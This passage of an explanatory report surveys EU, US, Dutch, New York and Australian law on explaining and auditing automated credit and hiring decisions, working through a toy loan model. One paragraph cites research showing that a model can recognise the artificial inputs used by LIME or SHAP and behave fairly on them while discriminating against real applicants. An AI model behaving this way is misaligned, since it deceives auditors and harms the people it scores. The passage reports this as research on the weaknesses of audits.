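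The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like this, a national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the personal data would have altered the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the two assessments did differ, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why. The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement, since a plausible account of a different calculation would not satisfy them.

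Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The court rejected that blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The lender in the toy loan model might therefore persuade a court to let it withhold the exact 30 points for a steady income, but it couldn't make that decision itself.

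Lenders often buy their scores from other companies. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A scoring company can therefore have these duties even when the lender makes the final choice.

### When the remedy is human review

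Even a perfect explanation doesn't make a prohibited automated decision lawful. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it deactivated drivers' accounts. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022, without any human involvement, software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator, CNIL.

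Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes the Dutch authority as finding two breaches: Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about them. Telling every driver exactly which rating or fraud signal led to the deactivation would have partly remedied the second breach, but it would not have put a person in charge of the decision. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber strongly disagrees with the ruling, plans to appeal, and says its policies include human reviews.

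### Has the AI Act's right begun?

If a loan officer really makes the decision, with a model's score as one piece of evidence, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant to fill this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, if the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (Future of Life Institute, *Article 86*). That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

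Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. But the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

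However, the postponed sections include Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The lender could also cite the amended Article 111. Under that article, if a high-risk system is already in use when Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

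The lender's reading seems stronger, especially because of Article 111. The postponement probably deprives Article 86 of most of its effect, even though the article's start date is unchanged. Even after December 2027, an applicant might have no right to an explanation under the Act if a private lender keeps using an old scoring system unchanged. The GDPR still applies to fully automated refusals.

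### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

In the United States, applicants who are refused credit have a right to the reasons, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must usually notify the applicant within 30 days. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from this duty.

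The duty is narrower than the European one. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender must give reasons that it actually scored, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's stay was too short.

The commentary also suggests how to choose the reasons. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. It may instead use the average for all applicants. The regulator has in effect approved two reference cases, which can produce different reasons.

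In the worked audit of the toy loan model, 59 people scored 70, the lowest passing score in the table. On average, they got 30 points for a steady income, 11.9 for a clean payment record and 8.1 from the joint bonus for income and a long stay. The first refused applicant scored 30 points below these averages on income and 8.1 below on the joint bonus. Income is clearly the main reason for the refusal. The lender might also list length of residence, although a longer stay alone would not have helped. The second refused applicant scored 11.9 points below on payments and 8.1 below on the bonus, so the method gives both as reasons.

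The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, which concern disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes, but not this duty to give reasons.

### Audit duties in hiring and lending

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an audit but no explanation of individual results. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of people selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one. If the tool gives scores,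 the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The employer must publish a summary with these rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each category and the source of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule, although other discrimination law still applies. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool and the characteristics it assesses, but the law doesn't give rejected candidates a right to know the reasons.

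Few employers seem to publish audits. For the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't check, so these results don't prove that the rest broke it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected candidate can't see differences in how a tool treats groups.

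US lending law has never had a general audit duty like New York's, but lenders had reason to compare groups because Regulation B recognised disparate-impact liability. This applies when a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Under the CFPB's new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, ECOA provides no such liability. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) reports that the rule removes wording dating from 1977, and links the change to a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact rules across the government. Orrick reports about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed.

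According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. In the toy model, an approval ratio of 0.70 caused largely by the address feature would no longer be enough for the CFPB to act on. The case would be different if the lender had chosen that feature as a stand-in for race.

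Disparate-impact liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) adds that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. For loans other than home loans, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, so they have to estimate it for the analysis, for example from surnames and addresses.

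The EU has started to address the same obstacle. The July 2026 amendments let organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data is insufficient and the organisations meet strict safeguards. For high-risk systems, the duty to examine training data for bias is among those postponed to December 2027 or later.

From 10 December 2026, Australian law will require an organisation's privacy policy to state what kinds of personal information its computer programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. The rule doesn't require an audit or reasons for individual decisions. Someone refused a loan could learn from the policy that the lender uses income data in automated decisions, but not that income was the reason for the refusal.

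### Would LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual be enough?

None of these laws requires lenders to use a particular method. In the US, SHAP is the easiest method to defend, because averaging over applicants just above the passing mark closely resembles the comparison in the official commentary. The Dutch authority's draft guidance, published in April 2026, calls for the weights of the factors in the individual decision and mentions SHAP and LIME as ways to calculate them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

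*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* makes it harder to rely on such numbers alone. An applicant may find a chart of Shapley shares no easier to understand than a formula. LIME's output is also an approximation, so it is hard to describe as the procedure "actually applied". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists instability as a weakness of LIME and warns that SHAP can be manipulated. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest lender could fool either method with a model that recognises the artificial cases the method creates and treats them fairly, while still discriminating against real applicants.

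*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores methods from 1 to 5 on how well they meet the requirements of Article 86. SHAP was among the best for faithfulness and robustness, while Anchors and decision trees did best on complexity. The scores are context-dependent judgments, so a high score doesn't show that a court would accept the explanation.

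The judgment's remark about different personal data directly supports giving a counterfactual, which can also reveal unlawful treatment. PPC Land describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically refused him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. But the judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. The first refused applicant couldn't learn from "With a steady income, you would have been approved" that the lender also used payment and address data. In the US, a lender could leave out a principal reason if it gave the second applicant only one of two equally short counterfactuals.

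Legal experts have doubts about all these methods. State and colleagues showed a small group of them explanations of a credit decision and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short on information, and State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The Dutch draft says that organisations may need to add information to a method's output. It also says that no technique is adequate yet for opaque models, and it rejects a language model's explanation of itself. The authority planned to publish final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

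Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards could help organisations meet the AI Act's requirements. The cards would address their finding that local explanations can be uninformative without further assumptions about the model. In Europe, the most defensible combination seems to be a counterfactual, a list of the data used and a statement of where the counterfactual holds. An American lender should start from the principal reasons for its decision.

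### A notice for the first refused applicant

The lender could write:

> We refused your loan because our records show no steady income. This left your score at 40, and approval requires 60. With a steady income and still no missed payments, you would score at least 70 under our current system, and we would approve the loan no matter how long you had lived at your address.

The first sentence gives the specific reason that US law requires and the record the applicant should check. The second gives the kind of information that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests. Together, the two sentences mention all three features. They also avoid words like "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear for such explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026).

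A notice that meets the law needs more than two sentences. A European lender that decides automatically must also say that the decision was automated and tell the applicant how to reach a person who can review the refusal. An American lender must add a standard statement about credit discrimination and name its supervising agency. If the applicant does have a steady income, the quickest remedy in either place is probably to send the lender proof and ask it to correct the record and reconsider. Neither lender would have to include in its notice how often it refuses people in other groups.
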